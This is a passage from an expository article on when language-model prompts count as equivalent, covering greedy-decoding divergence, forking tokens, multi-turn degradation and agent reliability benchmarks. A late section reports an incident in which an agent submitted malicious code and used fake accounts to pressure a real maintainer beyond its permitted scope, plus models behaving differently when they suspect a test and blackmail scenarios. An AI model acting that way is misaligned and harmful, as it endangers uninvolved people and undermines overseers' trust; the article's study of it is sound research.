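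The outputs separated only at near-ties, where the top two tokens had almost the same score. At all 296 first divergences across the three comparisons, the top two scores in the reference run were within 0.375 of each other. A gap of 0.375 makes the top token about 1.45 times as probable as the second. Only 10.9 percent of all positions had a gap that small.

*Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant* (Du, Khan and colleagues, 2026) supports the same explanation. It compares greedy outputs in two 16-bit formats, bfloat16 and float16 (which has 11 significant binary digits). In TinyLlama, a 1.1-billion-parameter model, the rounding error inside the network was about as large for outputs that stayed identical as for those that separated. But the average gap between the top two scores was 5.7 for the identical outputs and 0.04 for the others.

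Outputs rarely separate when the model computes with more digits. Yuan, Li and colleagues (*Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, 2025) ran a seven-billion-parameter reasoning model (DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B) on competition mathematics problems, using 12 different combinations of chip type, chip count and batch size. The greedy outputs diverged on over 90 percent of problems in bfloat16, but on only 2.2 percent in float32, which has 24 significant binary digits. These rates aren't directly comparable with Khan and Kumar R's 60 percent, because a problem counted as diverged if any of its 12 outputs differed, and each output could run to 32,768 tokens.

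### A hazard for each token

The hazard h is the probability that two texts separate at the next token, given that they have matched so far. If it is the same at every token, the share of texts that have separated after T tokens is

1 − (1 − h)^T.

This is the coupling bound again, with a measured probability in place of an upper limit.

Khan and Kumar R provide the numbers to test this formula. They ran the speculative method along the reference texts by teacher forcing and counted the positions where its top token differed from the reference. On 42 arithmetic problems, they differed at 37 of 5,253 positions, so the hazard h is about 0.007. The formula then predicts that 1 − 0.993^128, or 59 percent, of texts will separate within 128 tokens. In the main experiment, 41 percent of the arithmetic texts did. On 60 questions from two other benchmarks, the measured hazard was 0.0195. The formula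 predicts 92 percent for that hazard, and the actual share was 80 percent.

Both predictions are too high, probably because the hazard varies between prompts. Suppose half the prompts have a hazard of 0.014 and the other half have a hazard of zero. The average is still 0.007, but only 42 percent of texts separate within 128 tokens. Texts from high-hazard prompts separate early, so the texts that still match increasingly come from low-hazard prompts.

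Much of this variation comes from the number of near-ties. The top two scores were within 0.25 of each other at 5.6 percent of positions in the arithmetic answers, and at 10.2 and 10.8 percent in the two sets of science answers. Speculative decoding changed 41 percent of the arithmetic texts, but 81 and 74 percent of the science texts. A tester can therefore learn more about how fragile a greedy output is from its near-ties than from its length alone.

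### Do longer answers separate more often?

For any given pair of runs, the share of texts that have separated can only grow with length, because a text that has separated stays different. Yet Du and colleagues found no increase when they moved from school arithmetic to competition mathematics, where the answers were about three times as long:

| Model | Arithmetic, about 170 tokens | Competition problems | Average length of competition answers |
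|---|---|---|---|
| TinyLlama-1.1B | 59% separated | 56% separated | 606 tokens |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 69% separated | 70% separated | 438 tokens |

A constant hazard can't explain this. If 59 percent of TinyLlama's texts separate within 170 tokens, about 96 percent should separate within 606. The competition test had only 50 problems, but that is enough to rule out such a large increase.

Du and colleagues suggest that the share had already levelled off. Their breakdown of TinyLlama's 100 arithmetic problems fits this explanation. Thirty-three texts separated in about the first 50 tokens. Fifteen of the other 67 separated in the next 50 tokens, and 11 of the remaining 52 separated later, although texts could run to 256 tokens. The chance per token that a remaining text separates therefore seems to fall as the fragile texts drop out.

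In Khan and Kumar R's speculative run, 48 of 150 texts separated in the first 64 tokens and 42 of the remaining 102 in the next 64, so the hazard was, if anything, rising slightly. Any levelling off for that model would have to come after 128 tokens.

The two findings are compatible if the chance of separating at each token differs between prompts and models, but the data don't fully settle whether it does. Du and colleagues compared different problems, so the competition answers may differ from the arithmetic ones in more than length. Some greedy outputs may also fall into repetition, where each next token is nearly certain and rounding is unlikely to change it. A better test would follow the same pairs of outputs for thousands of tokens and record when each pair separates.

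### Different text, answer or distribution

The text can change without changing the answer, and either can change without much change in the model's probabilities. *Stochastic CHAOS* (Joshi, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar distinction between bitwise determinism, where every run gives the same output; distributional reproducibility, where outputs vary but their frequencies stay the same; and semantic stability, where only the meaning or the task outcome must stay the same.

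The effect of rounding on answers varied widely. In this table, the science row comes from Khan and Kumar R's speculative run and the others from Du and colleagues:

| Model and task | Text changed | Answer or outcome changed |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B, science questions | 78% | Chosen option: 0 of 52 changed texts |
| TinyLlama-1.1B, arithmetic | 59% | Final number: 42% of problems |
| Qwen2.5-3B, arithmetic | 82% | Right to wrong or the reverse: 19% of problems |
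| Qwen2.5-3B, programming | 74% | Whether the program passed its tests: 2% of problems |

Khan and Kumar R found a different option in only 2 of 192 changed texts across all their methods. Most replies named an option before the 128-token limit cut them off, so many of the divergences may have come after the choice.

A model's overall score can stay nearly the same even when individual answers change. Qwen2.5-3B solved 27 of the 100 arithmetic problems in bfloat16 and 28 in float16, but it solved nine only in bfloat16 and ten only in float16. Answers may be more stable when a model is good at the task. Llama-3.2-3B solved 66 percent of the problems with its usual chat format, and 2 percent of its answers switched between right and wrong.

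Two runs can produce different greedy texts even when their probabilities hardly differ. In one example from Yuan and colleagues, the first run gave "know" a probability of 49.75 percent and "have" 43.91 percent, while the second gave "have" 46.65 percent and "know" 46.64 percent. The difference is about one bfloat16 step in the scores. Under greedy decoding, the first run always picks "know" and the second always picks "have", so the total variation distance between their outputs is 1, the maximum. Under sampling, the first run picks "know" about 50 percent of the time and the second about 47 percent, so the distance for this token is only 0.03.

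The same can hold for a whole text of moderate length. Suppose every one of 128 tokens is a choice between two equally likely options, and rounding shifts the gap between their scores by 0.1 each time. The KL divergence is then about 0.00125 per token and 0.16 in total, so by Pinsker's inequality the total variation distance between the distributions over texts is at most 0.28. Most tokens in real outputs are not near-ties, so the true distance is probably smaller. The bound grows with length and reaches 1, the largest possible distance, at 1,600 tokens.

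Accuracy scores also suggest that rounding has little effect on the distribution. On 30 problems from a 2024 mathematics competition, the DeepSeek model's greedy accuracy had a standard deviation of 9.2 percentage points across Yuan and colleagues' 12 set-ups, about what you'd get by tossing a coin for each problem. When they averaged over 64 sampled answers per problem, the standard deviation across six set-ups was 0.4 points in bfloat16 and 0.7 in float32. Averaging 64 answers would by itself shrink random variation by a factor of eight, so changing the hardware seems to have acted much like drawing a new random sample.

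Yuan and colleagues find that average scores usually vary more in bfloat16 than in float32. But one model's average on the 2024 competition was identical in all six float32 set-ups, which suggests every set-up used the same random numbers. If so, float32 runs would mostly repeat the same samples, while bfloat16 runs would produce new ones. Scores could therefore vary more in bfloat16 even if the underlying distribution had barely changed.

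### Forking tokens

Some tokens do redirect everything that follows. In *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation*, Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues (2024) looked for them in answers from GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model. They generated a greedy answer to each question. At every position in that answer, they added each token with a probability of at least 5 percent to the text so far and sampled 30 continuations. Another model extracted the final answers. This method shows how the likely final answer depends on each token, but it takes about a million tokens per question, so they tested only about 30 questions in each of seven tasks.

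One question required the model to identify an actress born on 19 June 1972. Continuations from each of the first 33 tokens of the greedy answer most often ended with the correct answer, Robin Tunney. The next token began the name Mia Sara, and from then on nearly all continuations ended with that wrong answer. Starting the name with "Robin" instead led to a completely different set of final answers.

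A token that changes the final answer may look unimportant. In a problem about weekly electricity use whose correct answer was 21, the most common final answer was $3,528 if the next token was an opening bracket and $504 if it was a different likely token.

Bigelow and colleagues looked for such jumps systematically by testing whether the distribution of final answers changed abruptly along each greedy text. They found at least one in 27 to 43 percent of questions in the four mathematics and general-knowledge tasks. The share was 63 percent for joining the last letters of four names, 7 percent for short stories and zero for a simple coin-flip puzzle.

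The paper also estimates how often a sampled answer would finish without a token that greatly changed the likely outcome. The average was only 13 to 33 percent, depending on the task, and 20 percent even for the coin-flip puzzle. These figures may exaggerate the instability. The 30 continuations are random samples, so likely texts already come up more often, but the paper also weights each one by its probability. Long texts can differ in probability by many orders of magnitude, so one or two can dominate the result. Chance alone could then make two tokens seem to lead to different answers.

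Rounding can change the greedy choice at a near-tie, but the answer may be the same either way. At a fork, the options lead to different answers, even if one is much more likely. In one physics question, the token that decided the answer had a 54 percent probability of being "9" and a 29 percent probability of being "8". Rounding would almost never reverse that order, but sampling would often pick "8".

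### Resampling a chain of reasoning

Reasoning models write a long chain of thought before they answer, so researchers often resample it sentence by sentence. In *Thought Anchors*, Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025) chose ten competition problems that a 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek model solved between 25 and 75 percent of the time. For each problem they took one correct and one incorrect solution. The solutions averaged 144 sentences.

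To test a sentence, they cut the solution off just before it and let the model continue 100 times. They kept the continuations in which the model replaced the sentence with one of a different meaning. They used KL divergence to compare the final answers from these continuations with those from 100 continuations that kept the original sentence. With 100 samples, the share of continuations that reach a given answer has a standard error of five percentage points when it is near one half, so this method can detect large effects but not small ones.

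Sentences that set out a plan or reconsidered an earlier step had the largest effects, and calculations had smaller ones. When the researchers instead made the model answer immediately after each sentence, calculations seemed the most important. The results differ because an answer can depend on a calculation that the model will usually do anyway once it has chosen a plan. Removing one instance of that calculation therefore has little effect on where the reasoning ends up.

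Bogdan and colleagues also measured a sentence's effect with the text held fixed. They blocked all attention to the sentence and recorded how much the next-token distributions changed over the rest of the original solution. These changes correlated only weakly with the effect of resampling on later sentences, with an average rank correlation of 0.20, or 0.34 for sentences fewer than five apart. Sampling noise accounts for some of this mismatch. But blocking attention captures only a sentence's direct effect on each later token, leaving out the indirect effects through the text in between, which resampling includes.

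The study used problems on which the model's answers varied, so it shows which sentences mattered in hard problems but not how common such sentences are in general. *Thought Branches* (2025) resampled reasoning in which models expressed concern for their own preservation and found that these sentences, though they sound important, had little effect on the final decision.

Resampling can also improve answers. *Beyond the Last Answer* (2025) stops a solution at several intermediate points, has the model finish it from each one and takes the most common answer. This raised accuracy over the original solution's answer by up to 13 percent on problems from the 2024 competition and up to 10 percent on those from 2025. A single chain of reasoning can therefore end in a different answer from the one the model reaches most often from the same intermediate steps.

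Researchers can also insert their own text into a model's reasoning. *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) adds a hint to the reasoning of three open models and samples 100 replies to each of 50 queries, with and without the hint. As with any chosen prefix, the replies don't show how often the model would reason that way on its own.

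## Equivalence when users and tools reply

In a conversation or an agent's task, the model writes only part of the text. A user asks a follow-up question, or a tool returns a search result or an error message, and the software adds the reply to the prefix before the model continues. Two prompts that lead to almost the same text when the model writes alone may lead to very different behaviour once a user or tool replies.

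An environment is a rule that assigns a probability to each possible reply, given the exchange so far. It can represent a user, a tool or a whole computer system. The transcript is the full sequence of the model's messages and the environment's replies. Two prompts are interactively equivalent relative to a set of environments if they produce the same distribution of transcripts with every environment in the set.

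Whether two prompts are equivalent depends on the chosen set of environments. The two apple questions that both led to the answer "7" are equivalent if the conversation ends there, but not if a user then asks how many apples the shop had at first.

### Exact equivalence survives any reply

Continuation-equivalent prompts are also interactively equivalent, whatever the environments are. Write m₁, m₂, … for the model's messages, r₁, r₂, … for the replies, and e for the environment's probabilities. After prompt a, a transcript with two model messages has probability

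p(m₁ | a) × e(r₁ | m₁) × p(m₂ | a m₁ r₁).

A longer transcript adds more model and environment factors. Under prompt b, the environment's factors stay the same because they depend only on the exchange. The model's factors also stay the same because continuation equivalence covers every string that can follow the prompt, including strings that contain replies.

The argument requires the same environment for both prompts. A user remembers what they asked for, so two users with different requests may react differently to the same answer. A tool may have access to different files in the two cases. The transcripts can then differ even if the model treats the prompts identically.

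### A tool that sometimes fails

Approximate equality of self-generated text gives no such guarantee. Suppose an agent must make 20 calls to a file server. Prompt a tells it to stop if the server returns an error, and prompt b tells it to retry with administrator rights. Assume the two prompts lead to the same next-token distributions until an error appears.

First, suppose the model writes the whole transcript, including the server's replies. If it writes an error message with probability 10⁻⁶ per call, the chance of an error somewhere in 20 calls is at most 20 × 10⁻⁶, or 0.00002. The total variation distance between the two distributions over transcripts has the same upper bound.

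The real server returns an error on 5 percent of calls. When the agent is connected to it, the chance of at least one error in 20 calls is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64 percent. If the agent always follows its instructions, the distance between the prompts is also about 0.64, roughly 32,000 times the earlier limit. The model is the same in both cases, and only the source of the replies has changed.

A tester who sampled 100 self-generated transcripts would have at most a 0.2 percent chance of seeing an error. Five runs with the real server would show at least one error more than 99 percent of the time.

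Each user or tool reply has the same probability under both prompts, so only the model's own tokens add to the sequence KL. The average is now over the transcripts that occur in that environment, so a server that often fails gives much more weight to the prefixes where the prompts differ. Detours similarly took the taxi models to prefixes that their own routes rarely reached.

### Tests made of actions and observations

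Research on controlled systems, such as robots, already has a way to separate a tester's actions from the system's responses. *Predictive State Representations* (Singh, James and Rudary, 2012) describes a system's state by predictions about tests that someone could perform on it. Each test is a sequence of actions and observations, and its probability is the chance of getting those observations if the tester takes those actions.

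*Closing the Learning-Planning Loop with Predictive State Representations* (2009) emphasises that the actions in a test are interventions, so the test's probability doesn't include how likely anyone was to take them. For a language model, the actions are the messages from users and tools, and the observations are what the model writes. In the file-server example, the test "return an error, then see whether the agent asks for administrator rights" has probability 0 after prompt a and 1 after prompt b. When the model generates all the text itself, the same sequence has probability 0 after a and only 10⁻⁶ per call after b, because the model first has to write the error.

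If two histories give every test the same probability, no further experiment of this kind can distinguish them. For some systems, a short list of tests is enough to predict all the others. Suppose a lamp either works or is permanently broken. A working lamp lights up on 90 percent of presses, and a broken one never does. Let q be the probability that the next press lights the lamp, given what has happened so far. The probability that the next two presses both light it is 0.9q, and the probability that neither does is 1 − 1.1q. The probabilities of all longer tests also follow from q, so two histories with the same q are equivalent.

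*Reconciling Rewards with Predictive State Representations* (2021) calls such a list a core set. The probability of any other test is a weighted sum of the probabilities of the tests in the core set. Here, the core set contains the single press and an empty test that always succeeds. The same linear algebra limited how far we had to look in a hidden Markov model. No one has found a short list that is exact for a large language model, so testers still have to decide which replies to try.

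### Decisions that the transcript doesn't show

Two systems can produce the same transcripts but make their decisions at different times. Suppose a user tells a chatbot to think of heads or tails, and the chatbot answers "Ready". When the user asks for the choice, the chatbot says "heads" or "tails" with equal probability. One chatbot chooses before it says "Ready" and stores the choice in hidden memory, while another chooses only when asked. Their traces, the sequences that an observer can see, have the same distribution.

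Probabilistic bisimulation is a stricter relation that also compares the states that the systems pass through. It sorts states into groups so that any two states in a group have the same probability of producing a given visible output and moving to a given group. The chatbots fail this condition because, after "Ready", the first is in a state that can lead only to "heads" or in one that can lead only to "tails", while the second is in a state that can lead to either.

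A user can't tell the chatbots apart from one conversation. A tester can distinguish them by copying the whole system after "Ready" and questioning both copies, because copies of the first chatbot always agree, while copies of the second agree only half the time.

Continuation equivalence and bisimulation are the same relation for a language model whose full text is visible, because every random choice the model makes is a token in that text. Continuation-equivalent prompts give each next token the same probability and stay equivalent after it, which is what bisimulation requires. The relations can differ when a service hides the model's reasoning but keeps it in the context. An agent may then decide to delete a file several messages before the visible transcript shows that decision.

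### The same task in one message or several

Some experiments on conversations and agents change the prompt or the history, which tests equivalence directly. Others repeat the same prompt and so measure how much the results vary by chance.

In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) changed both the prompt and the history. They took 600 instructions from six tasks, including programming, database queries and school mathematics, and split each into small pieces of information. In one problem, a boy makes 20 snowballs an hour, 2 melt every 15 minutes, and the model must work out how long he needs to make 60. In the split version, the first message contains only the question of how long it will take, and later messages give the numbers.

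Laban and colleagues gave 15 models each task in three forms: the original instruction, a single message listing all the pieces, and a conversation in which another language model played the user and revealed at most one piece per message. They ran each combination ten times, producing more than 200,000 conversations. Models scored on average 95.1 percent as high with the list as with the original instruction, but their scores in the conversation were 39 percent lower than with the original. The scoring favored the conversation, because the researchers counted the best answer from any turn, according to the published version of the study.

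The original prompt and the list prompt have similar averages, which suggests that the rewording did little harm. Similar averages don't show that each task had the same chance of success under both prompts. The conversation differs from the list in more than wording, because in the conversation the model has to reply before it has all the information.

A further test isolates the effect of the history. At the end of some conversations, the simulated user repeated all the pieces in one message. These are GPT-4o's average scores on four of the tasks:

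| How the information arrived | Score |
|---|---|
| Original instruction | 93.0 |
| One message listing all the pieces | 90.9 |
| One piece per message | 59.1 |
| One piece per message, repeating all earlier pieces each time | 65.3 |
| One piece per message, then a final message with all the pieces | 76.6 |

The final message in the last row contained the same information as the list, but the score was 14 points lower. The earlier exchange added no facts about the task, but it did contain the model's previous attempts. Laban and colleagues found that models often answered too soon and then relied on those answers.

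Most of the loss came from greater variation between runs. Models' scores in their best runs fell by about 15 percent, while the gap between their best and worst runs more than doubled. Lowering the temperature to zero reduced that gap to 2.8 points for GPT-4o on the original instructions, but in conversations the gap stayed at around 30 points, even when the simulated user's temperature was also zero.

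Newer models have the same problem to a lesser degree. Laban's team repeated the test with models from GPT-5 onward, and the average loss in accuracy fell from 39 to 33 percent, according to The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy*. On Python programming, some models lost only 10 to 20 percent.

*Found in Conversation* (2026) calls a single message and a series of messages information-equivalent if they contain the same information in total. Its training method closed 75 to 100 percent of the gap on the mathematics task, which means much of the loss there can be avoided even when the facts arrive gradually. But information equivalence doesn't imply interactive equivalence. A good model should ask for the missing details after the first message of a split task, but answer after the full instruction.

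The size of the loss is also hard to predict from performance on single messages. In *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (2026), a study of question answering with document search, Llama-3.3-70B scored 5.1 points above a Gemma model when the whole question came in one message, but the two scored about the same when the question came in pieces. This comparison again varies the prompt and the history together.

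### Replacing the model's earlier replies

Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What If LLMs Ate Their Words*, compared histories more directly. They ran split tasks with five models and saved the conversations. They then replayed the same user messages, but replaced each of the model's earlier replies with "Acknowledged", and compared the model's new final answer with the original.

All five models scored lower in conversation than with the full instruction. On a scale from 0 to 1, the drop ranged from 0.137 for GPT-5.6 Luna to 0.224 for Qwen3-14B, and was 0.164 for Grok 4.5. Across 2,973 conversations, replacing the replies raised the average score only slightly, from 0.550 to 0.577.

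The average change was small, but there were large changes in both directions. On tasks with a right or wrong result, the replacement turned 303 of 595 failures into successes and 195 of 1,329 successes into failures, changing the outcome in about 26 percent of these conversations. The replacement helped most when the model had to produce commands for other software (+0.223) and hurt results in programming (−0.133), perhaps because earlier replies contained useful code.

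Shorter histories don't explain the effect. Across 264 conversations, the average gain was 0.069 when the single word "Acknowledged" replaced each original reply, and 0.068 when the word was repeated to match the original reply's length.

Some of the changed outcomes are due to chance, though, because rerunning a model can change its answer even at temperature zero. To measure this, Li and colleagues replayed 40 conversations with Qwen3-14B, both with and without the replacement. The score was 0.358 higher with the replacement than without it, so the history clearly affected the score. However, the model had originally done badly in most of these conversations, so the figure doesn't apply to conversations in general.

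They also replaced one reply at a time in 237 conversations where the model had done worse than with the full instruction. On average, 31.5 percent of the replacements improved the final score, 10.8 percent lowered it and 57.6 percent made no difference. The reply's distance from the end hardly mattered. But when they repeated 60 replacements that had seemed to have large effects, only 43 gave the same kind of result in all three runs.

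These replays keep the user's messages fixed. In a real conversation, a user who received "Acknowledged" instead of an answer would probably write something different next, so the full effect of changing a reply could be larger or smaller than the replays indicate.

A drop in scores during a conversation is weaker evidence about the effect of earlier exchanges, because the questions change too. In *ThReadMed-QA* (2026), which uses real patients' questions and follow-ups, GPT-5's average score fell from 75.2 on the first question to 59.0 on the third, and GPT-4o's fell from 58.2 to 50.2. The later questions may have been harder. A direct test would be to give the model the same third question after different earlier exchanges.

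### Running the same task again

Studies of tool-using agents often repeat each task. In tau-bench, a widely used 2024 benchmark, an agent handles requests from a simulated customer and uses tools to change a database. *How Can Input Reformulation Improve Tool Usage Accuracy* (2025) describes the benchmark's 50 airline and 115 retail tasks and notes that both the customer's messages and the agent's replies can vary between runs.

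Tau-bench introduced pass^k, the probability that an agent succeeds in all k runs of a task. The older pass@k is the probability that at least one of the k runs succeeds, as *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) explains. An agent that succeeds half the time on every task has a pass^3 of 12.5 percent and a pass@3 of 87.5 percent.

A successor, *τ-Knowledge* (2026), adds a banking domain where the agent must search a collection of documents to find the rules and even some of its tools. According to *Learning on the Job* (2026), the best published agents solved around 25 percent of its 97 tasks in a single run, and about 40 percent when the relevant documents were already in the system prompt. Changing the prompt raised the score, but the two prompts contain different information, so no one would expect them to be equivalent.

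More recent models still vary considerably between runs. *FinancialAuditBench* (2026) ran each task eight times, and *E-Bench* (2026), which tests changes to data in commercial software, ran each task three times:

| Model and benchmark | Average success | At least one success | Success in every run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5, FinancialAuditBench | 69% | 87% | 44% |
| Claude Fable 5.1, FinancialAuditBench | 66% | 82% | 31% |
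| GPT-6 Astra, FinancialAuditBench | 44% | 76% | 13% |
| Kimi-K3, E-Bench | 74% | 88% | 59% |

If Opus 5.5 had a 69 percent chance of success on every audit task, it would succeed in all eight runs on only 5 percent of them. It actually did so on 44 percent, which means that it solved many tasks almost every time and failed others almost every time.

Models with similar average scores can differ in consistency. In *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (2026), a software engineering benchmark, Opus 5.5 earned full credit in 26.6 percent of runs and GPT-6 Astra in 23.4 percent. Opus 5.5 earned full credit at least once on 47 tasks, compared with 36 for Astra, but Astra earned it in all five runs on 15 tasks, compared with 9 for Opus 5.5.

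Some models are reliable even on long tasks. *APIFlow-Bench* (2026) gave 19 models 467 tasks, each a long series of software calls that depend on earlier results. Depending on the model, 85.4 to 92.3 percent of tasks succeeded at least once in five runs, and 42.2 to 86.1 percent succeeded in all five. Requiring success in all five runs lowered the strongest models' scores by only 1.8 to 3.8 points from their averages, compared with 26.3 points for GPT-5.4-mini.

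These repeated runs show how easily a tester could mistake chance for an effect of the prompt, although none of them compares two different prompts. In *CRM-Agent-Bench* (2026), Gemini 3.8 Flash solved 480 of 555 customer-management tasks in each of two rounds, but 30 tasks changed from success to failure or the reverse. If the tester had reworded the prompts between rounds, they might have attributed all 30 changes to the new wording.

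### Changing the prompt or the environment

In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) test 15 models on several kinds of change separately. To measure prompt robustness, they reword the instructions and divide the agent's accuracy with the new wording by its original accuracy. In other tests, they make tools time out or return errors, or change details of the environment such as the order of data fields. They conclude that reliability has improved only slightly as accuracy has risen.

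The prompt test is relevant to equivalence, but a perfect score doesn't establish it. An agent could get a perfect score by solving half the tasks with each wording, even if it never solved the same task with both. The score also can't exceed 1, so a rewording that raises accuracy from 60 to 80 percent counts as no change.

By making a tool fail, a tester can compare two environments for the same prompt and see what an agent does at prefixes that a reliable tool would never produce. *Beyond Function Calling* (2026) added recoverable tool failures to otherwise solvable tasks and found that agents often failed to notice the problem or recover from it. A tester would have to run two prompts with the same failures to find out whether they are equivalent after an error, as in the file-server example.

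*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) replaces tau-bench's simulated customers with people but keeps the same agent and scoring. Two prompts that are equivalent with the simulated customers may not be equivalent with people, who may write things the simulator never does.

### What a model answers and what it does

After a serious incident in July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) compared an agent's actions with its answers to questions about those actions. AISI had given the agent, Anthropic's Mythos 5, a cybersecurity exercise with internet access. AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) describes how the model submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer, a real person with no connection to the exercise, into accepting it. Mythos 5 went beyond the permitted scope in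 nine of 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) replayed the incident without internet access. They took the software's summary of the task from just before the attack and added evidence that the maintainer was real and unrelated to the exercise. They then either let the model continue for up to 50 turns with simulated tools or asked it directly about the maintainer and the scope of the exercise.

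With about four edits, Mythos 5 began to answer more often than not that an attack would be harmful and out of scope. But even with 16 edits, it attacked in every observed run when it continued the task. When the researchers also added a section that explicitly told it not to attack, it attacked in 3 of 25 runs.

This experiment compares histories, because each edit changes what the model has supposedly learned so far. The original summary and the one with 16 edits look equivalent if the tester records only whether the model attacks, but not if the tester records its answer to the direct question. The explicit instruction changed the actions too, although with 25 runs the true attack rate could be anywhere from about 3 to 31 percent.

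The direct question and the resumed task are also different tests of the same history, and a model's answer to the question wasn't enough to predict its actions. Six of the seven models in this experiment often attacked even when, asked about the same summary, they answered that an attack would harm real people. The exception, Claude Opus 5.5, never attacked.

The size of the gap depended on the question. When Järviniemi and colleagues asked only whether the maintainer was real, they found clear evidence of a gap in Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5. They suggest that alignment training may carry over better to direct questions than to long, difficult tasks, but they didn't have the training data to test this. They also found that as Mythos 5 got further into the task, it answered more often that the maintainer was simulated, even though the evidence didn't support this.

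To see whether the behaviour was limited to one incident, they built 100 other simulated scenarios and ran eight models in them. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outside target in 60 percent of runs, GPT-6 Astra in 32 percent and the other six in 8 percent or fewer. These figures compare models, so they don't show whether any two prompts or histories are equivalent.

The results also depend on how the models responded to a simulated environment. In 89 percent of runs, GPT-6 Astra stated in its reasoning that its tool results were fabricated, and it might act differently with real tools. Newer Anthropic models attacked less often than Mythos 5, but they also suspected more often that they were in an alignment test. Their lower attack rates could reflect better alignment, or the models could be acting differently when they suspect a test.

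## What a one-step analysis can show about agents

Running an agent hundreds of times with real or simulated tools is slow and expensive, whereas comparing two prompts on the next token takes one pass through the network for each. Testers would save a lot of work if the cheap comparison could replace the runs. The argument that it can goes like this:

1. The next-token map, which gives a distribution for each prefix, fixes the probability of everything the model does.
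2. The analysis shows that this map treats prompts a and b alike.
3. So the model will act alike after a and b.

The argument fails because it uses "this map" in two senses. By the product rule, the map's values at all prefixes together determine the model's behaviour, but the analysis covers only its values at a and b. The conclusion would follow if a and b were continuation equivalent, since continuation equivalence also covers text from users and tools. For the prompts with the codes 7294 and 7295, the model's predictions almost match at the start but differ a few tokens later.

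Researchers rarely state this argument, but some of what they write relies on it. Cavanagh and colleagues suggest choosing message templates for which the Fisher metric is small in the directions of likely customer edits. They write that such templates "will produce replies that are stable under rephrasing", but their data support at most the claim that the first token is stable.

FishBack, by Wang and colleagues, presents a theorem on preserving "non-target behavior" when someone edits a model's internal state. The term refers to the next-token probabilities of words other than the target, for example when the edit is meant to turn "run" into "runs". In GPT-2 Small, five other methods typically disturbed these probabilities 1.4 to 6.5 times as much as FishBack's method did. This is a good result about one token, but it doesn't show how the text continues after "runs".

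### Repeating the analysis at later prefixes

The same network computes every step of a generation, so a one-step analysis that works at the prompt also works after 1,000 more tokens. The difficulty is that there are too many possible prefixes to analyze each one.

Comparing distributions along one fixed text by teacher forcing takes little compute. Methods that need derivatives take much more. Cavanagh and colleagues, using a small model, needed about 95 seconds on one graphics processor for a message and its 50 variants. Repeating that at each of 200 reply tokens would take over five hours and would cover only one reply to one family of messages.

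Resampling also takes a lot of compute. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) samples 50 continuations from each reasoning step to see how often they reach the same final answer. For an answer with 600 steps, that means 30,000 continuations. The study excludes 19 percent of the responses from reasoning models because of their length, and reports mainly on models that don't produce long reasoning.

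Repeated one-step measurements can work well for a narrow question. In *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026) measured the probability of possible final answers at the end of each reasoning step. The answer typically became fixed at a sharp point, often well before the reasoning ended. They then tested this pattern by using it to stop the reasoning early, which shortened the reasoning by up to 55 percent with little effect on performance.

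For an agent, the comparison has to cover the texts the model writes after each prompt and the replies it receives from users and tools. Invented text can be a poor substitute for these. *Thought Branches* inserted sentences into models' reasoning to try to discourage blackmail in a test scenario. Handwritten sentences and sentences from other models mostly had almost no effect. Sentences with similar meanings that the model itself produced at that point had much larger effects, and some eliminated the blackmail.

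The environment also needs to vary. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* found that agents became less reliable when their environment changed but the task did not. Long histories also make it harder to find the cause of an action. In *Long-Horizon Agent Trajectory Attribution* (2026), two methods for tracing an agent's behaviour to its cause worked better when the cause came immediately before the behaviour than when other steps came in between.

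### When the inference holds

An inference from single steps to an agent's behaviour does hold under these conditions:

- The next-token distributions match to within a tolerance ε after shared continuations, not only at the prompt.
- The tolerance is a limit for the worst prefix, not an average.
- The prefixes include the histories that the intended users and tools can produce.
- The tester chooses the behaviour map before seeing the results.

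Suppose the model writes N tokens in total during a task. We can couple the two runs as before, and give both the same reply from the environment while their transcripts agree. The distance between the distributions of transcripts is then at most Nε, and so is the distance between the distributions of outcomes under any behaviour map. For an agent that writes 5,000 tokens, an ε of 0.00001 keeps the success rates within five percentage points of each other.

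In practice, testers have to rely on averages, which can support a claim about an environment only if the histories come from that environment.

The total effect also matters when no single step has a large one. In another experiment in *Thought Branches*, researchers gave a 14-billion-parameter model multiple-choice questions with a hint towards a wrong answer. They selected reasoning that led to the hinted answer without mentioning the hint, then gave the model the same question without the hint, along with longer and longer portions of that reasoning. Across 40 questions, the model gave the hinted answer more often as the portion grew, and the increase was usually gradual. Testing any one sentence would usually have shown only a small effect.

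A tester who hasn't chosen the behaviour map in advance could find that two prompts lead to different tool calls, then compare the final messages instead and report a match. Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026) avoided this in *Behavior Beyond Text* by defining 20 forbidden actions as short programs. One kind of program flags a tool call that leaves a required approval field empty.

### What one step can settle

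One reliable difference on the next token refutes exact equivalence, since the distance between two prompts never shrinks as the text gets longer. One-step comparisons can also rank many edits by their immediate effect, which helps testers decide which edits to examine with rollouts.

A large immediate effect may make no difference to the outcome. *Diversifying RLVR Rollouts via First-Token Exploration* (2026) describes an experiment that forced models to begin their answers with unlikely tokens. Gemma4-31B-it gave its most likely first token a probability of 0.995 and its twentieth most likely about 0.0000003. Yet it answered school mathematics problems correctly almost as often after the unlikely openings. Two prompts could therefore differ almost completely on the first token and lead to the same share of correct answers.

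A one-step analysis is sufficient when the output is a single token. Suppose a model reads a proposed tool call and writes "allow" or "block", and the software ignores anything after that. Two prompts with the same next-token distribution are then equivalent for this use. If the software refuses to run blocked calls, each call is also equally likely to run under either prompt.

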